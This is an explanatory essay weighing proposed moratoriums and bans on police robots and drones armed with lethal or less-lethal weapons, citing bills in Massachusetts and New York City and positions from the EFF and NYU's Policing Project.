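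The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, proposes a moratorium under which police could not arm a robot, use one in a way likely to injure someone, or threaten anyone with one. The ban would cover less-lethal force and could last until a task force had studied the weapons, consulted the communities most likely to face them and recommended safeguards. The centre argues that a moratorium is needed because American police are too well shielded from liability for their mistakes and nobody knows enough about how robots would change police behaviour.

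During a moratorium, people may die whom a robot could have saved. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a state bill against armed robots on similar grounds. Police Magazine quotes him explaining that police sometimes use remotely operated robots with less-lethal force to drive armed suspects out of a barricaded building. That is a fair point, because the alternative may be to send officers through the door, but it supports an exception for that situation and hardly justifies leaving every other use open. A moratorium also makes it harder to collect the evidence needed to end it, so the task force would have to rely on staged exercises and on data from places that allow the robots.

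A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2026 would write such exceptions into law. It would make it a crime to make, sell or operate a robot that carries a weapon, including chemical irritants and projectiles, with up to five years in state prison, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 5444*. Police could still use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies involving an imminent threat. They would have to report on their use of robots, as Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* explains. The emergency exception carries the same risk as San Francisco's wording, because the police decide in the moment whether it applies, but the reporting requirement would at least let others check that decision later.

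In June 2026 the EFF called on legislators to pass a stricter law that would cover both drones and ground robots, forbid all bodily harm by either, including pepper spray, Tasers and ramming, and stop cities from buying armed models. Covering both would close a gap. According to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*, a New York City bill would ban armed police robots but exempt drones. Drones are what most departments are buying. The ban on purchases matters because a department that owns an armed robot will be tempted to use it in the next crisis.

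Guariglia returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that Americans have no laws to protect them from armed police drones and robots. States such as Oregon and Virginia had in fact banned weapons on drones years earlier, but most of the country has no comparable rule.

The main objection to the EFF's position is that it treats pepper gel and bombs alike. If a drone could blind a gunman for ten seconds while pupils ran, a law banning it would be hard to defend to their parents. The EFF replies that nobody has shown the drones can do this, and that accepting them in schools would make armed drones seem normal elsewhere. On present evidence, this reply is persuasive for lethal weapons and for autonomous machines of any kind. It is less persuasive for a remotely piloted drone that may act only inside one building and after a shot has been fired, if someone independent counts its mistakes.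 A legislature could permit that use for a fixed period and require a new vote to continue it, so that the police would have to show results to keep the drone.
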